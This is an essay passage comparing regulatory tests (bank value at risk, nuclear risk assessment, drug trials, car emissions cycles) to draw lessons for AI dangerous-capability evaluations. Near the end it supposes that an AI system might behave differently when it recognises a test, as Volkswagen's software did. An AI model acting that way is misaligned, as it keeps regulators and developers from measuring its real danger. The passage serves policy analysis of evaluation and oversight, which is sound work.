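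A related flaw is that value at risk can leave out large but unlikely losses. Imagine a bond with a 0.8 per cent chance of losing $100 million and no other risk. Its value at risk is zero, because the loss happens less than 1 per cent of the time. If a bank held two such bonds that were independent of each other, the chance of losing at least $100 million would be about 1.6 per cent, so the value at risk would be $100 million. A bank that wanted to look safe could therefore take on rare but enormous risks. Mathematicians had published this objection by 1999.

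In 2007 and 2008 the models failed badly. Many relied on data from several calm years, so they gave low estimates of potential losses just as banks were building up large holdings of mortgage securities. Some big banks recorded dozens of exceptions in a year, but backtesting revealed the problem only after the losses had begun. The Basel Committee later acknowledged that most banks' trading losses had far exceeded the capital the rules required them to hold against those losses.

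In 2009 the regulators told banks, as an emergency fix, to add a second estimate calculated from a period of financial stress. In 2016 they adopted a replacement, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. For the single bond in the example, expected shortfall is $32 million (0.8 ÷ 2.5 × $100 million) instead of zero. The committee eventually set January 2023 as the date for the change, and the United States, the EU and Britain all missed it.

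Regulators knew about the weakness of value at risk for 17 years before they agreed to replace it, even though a catastrophic failure happened during that time. This was partly because value at risk is much easier to check than its replacement, since a bank only has to count the days when it lost more than the estimate. The new rules still use it for backtesting. An AI regulator may face the same choice between a test that auditors can check easily and one that measures the danger better.

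### Nuclear risk

The nuclear case differs because the regulator held back from regulating with an unproven method. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team started from events such as a broken pipe, traced the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could follow, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate how often each would end in disaster. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment.

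The study put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 per year. With 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every 200 years on average, so nobody could test the figure by waiting. The summary nevertheless compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

Critics attacked the study, and the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and worth using more widely, but that the study had greatly understated how uncertain its results were. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the risk estimate was too high or too low. Four months later, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, though it didn't abandon the method.

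In March 1979, two months after that decision, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. Although the study's estimate of the total risk was unreliable, its ranking of the dangers was valuable, and official inquiries into the accident recommended using its method more.

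The commission then introduced risk assessment gradually. It set up a programme to search plants' operating records for near misses that could have led to a damaged core. In 1988 it asked all plant operators to look for weaknesses in their own plants, and around 1990 it completed a new study of five plants that treated the uncertainties much more carefully. A 1995 policy statement called for wider use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside the existing engineering rules.

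Nuclear regulation is the best precedent for people who want to keep unproven tests out of binding rules. The method for estimating a plant's risk improved for 20 years without a law that made plants pass or fail on it, and the regulator stopped relying on a doubtful number within months. But the regulator could wait because it already required plants to have backup cooling systems and strong containment buildings, whatever their estimated risk. Most AI developers face no comparable requirements, so a government that kept capability tests out of its rules would have much less to rely on unless it required strong safeguards from every large developer.

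### What the successful tests had in common

A test was more likely to improve when people could see it fail. In the 1930s the maker of Banbar, a useless remedy for diabetes, defended it in court with letters of thanks from customers. Junod recounts that government officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that their writers had died of diabetes. The customers had believed that the product worked. Car owners were better able to notice extra fuel use, because they paid for the fuel and could keep records of it. But drivers can't see nitrogen oxides, and the public knew little about the problem for years after officials had measured it.

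An independent measure helps where failures are hard to see, but somebody also has to act on it. The Commission's research centre had good evidence against the old driving cycle in 2011, but national authorities kept using the cycle to approve cars. Banks compared their models with real profits and losses every day, but comparisons made in calm markets couldn't show how the models would perform in a crisis. Similarly, checking an AI test on harmless models reveals little about how the test will perform on a dangerous one.

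It also matters who can shape the test. Carmakers could tune their cars to a predictable test cycle, and banks built the models that determined how much capital they had to hold. Drug companies run most of their own trials too, so letting companies conduct their own tests isn't necessarily the problem. The FDA set the standard for an acceptable trial and could refuse to let a company sell the drug. That gave a company with a poor trial a reason to run a better one, whereas a carmaker with a misleading test result could go on selling the car.

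Dangerous-capability tests share more features with the troubled cases than with the successful ones, though the answer depends on the danger:

| Test | Are failures visible? | Independent measure | Role of the regulated companies | How long a known weakness lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Seldom to individual patients | Randomised control groups | Run the trials, to the FDA's standard | Decades for some older drugs |
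| Europe's old driving cycle | Yes for fuel, no for nitrogen oxides | Fuel records and portable meters | Tested in their own facilities and exploited loopholes | At least six years |
| Banks' value at risk | Mainly in a crisis | Daily profits and losses | Built the models | 17 years until regulators agreed on a replacement |
| Nuclear risk estimates | Very rarely | Equipment records and near misses | Little in the 1975 study, more in later assessments of their own plants | Four months |
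| AI tests for biological weapons | Perhaps not until an attack | Laboratory trials with novices, which are slow | Choose and run most of the tests | Not yet known |
| AI tests for cyberattacks | Sometimes | Practice networks and real attacks | Choose and run most of the tests | Not yet known |

The biological tests are the hardest to check. A danger they miss doesn't show up in a fuel bill or a trading loss, so they lack feedback, as Karnofsky's plan does. The best independent measure so far is a randomised trial like Active Site's, which has the same basic design as the drug trials that the FDA made compulsory. A drug trial that takes years is still useful when it ends because the drug stays the same for decades, but AI models change within months.

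Cyber tests are closer to the car exhaust tests of the 1970s, because evaluators can see whether an attack succeeds and can learn from real attacks, as European regulators now learn from fuel meters. But an AI system might still behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Regulators later dealt with that problem by measuring cars' emissions on the road. For AI, that would mean monitoring models in ordinary use, including failed attempts at misuse.

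The study of near misses might be the most practical thing to copy. Nuclear regulators couldn't wait for meltdowns to find out whether their estimates were right, so they studied the events that came closest. An AI regulator could do the same if developers had to report near misses. Investigators could then check whether the model's test scores before release had shown any sign of the problem.
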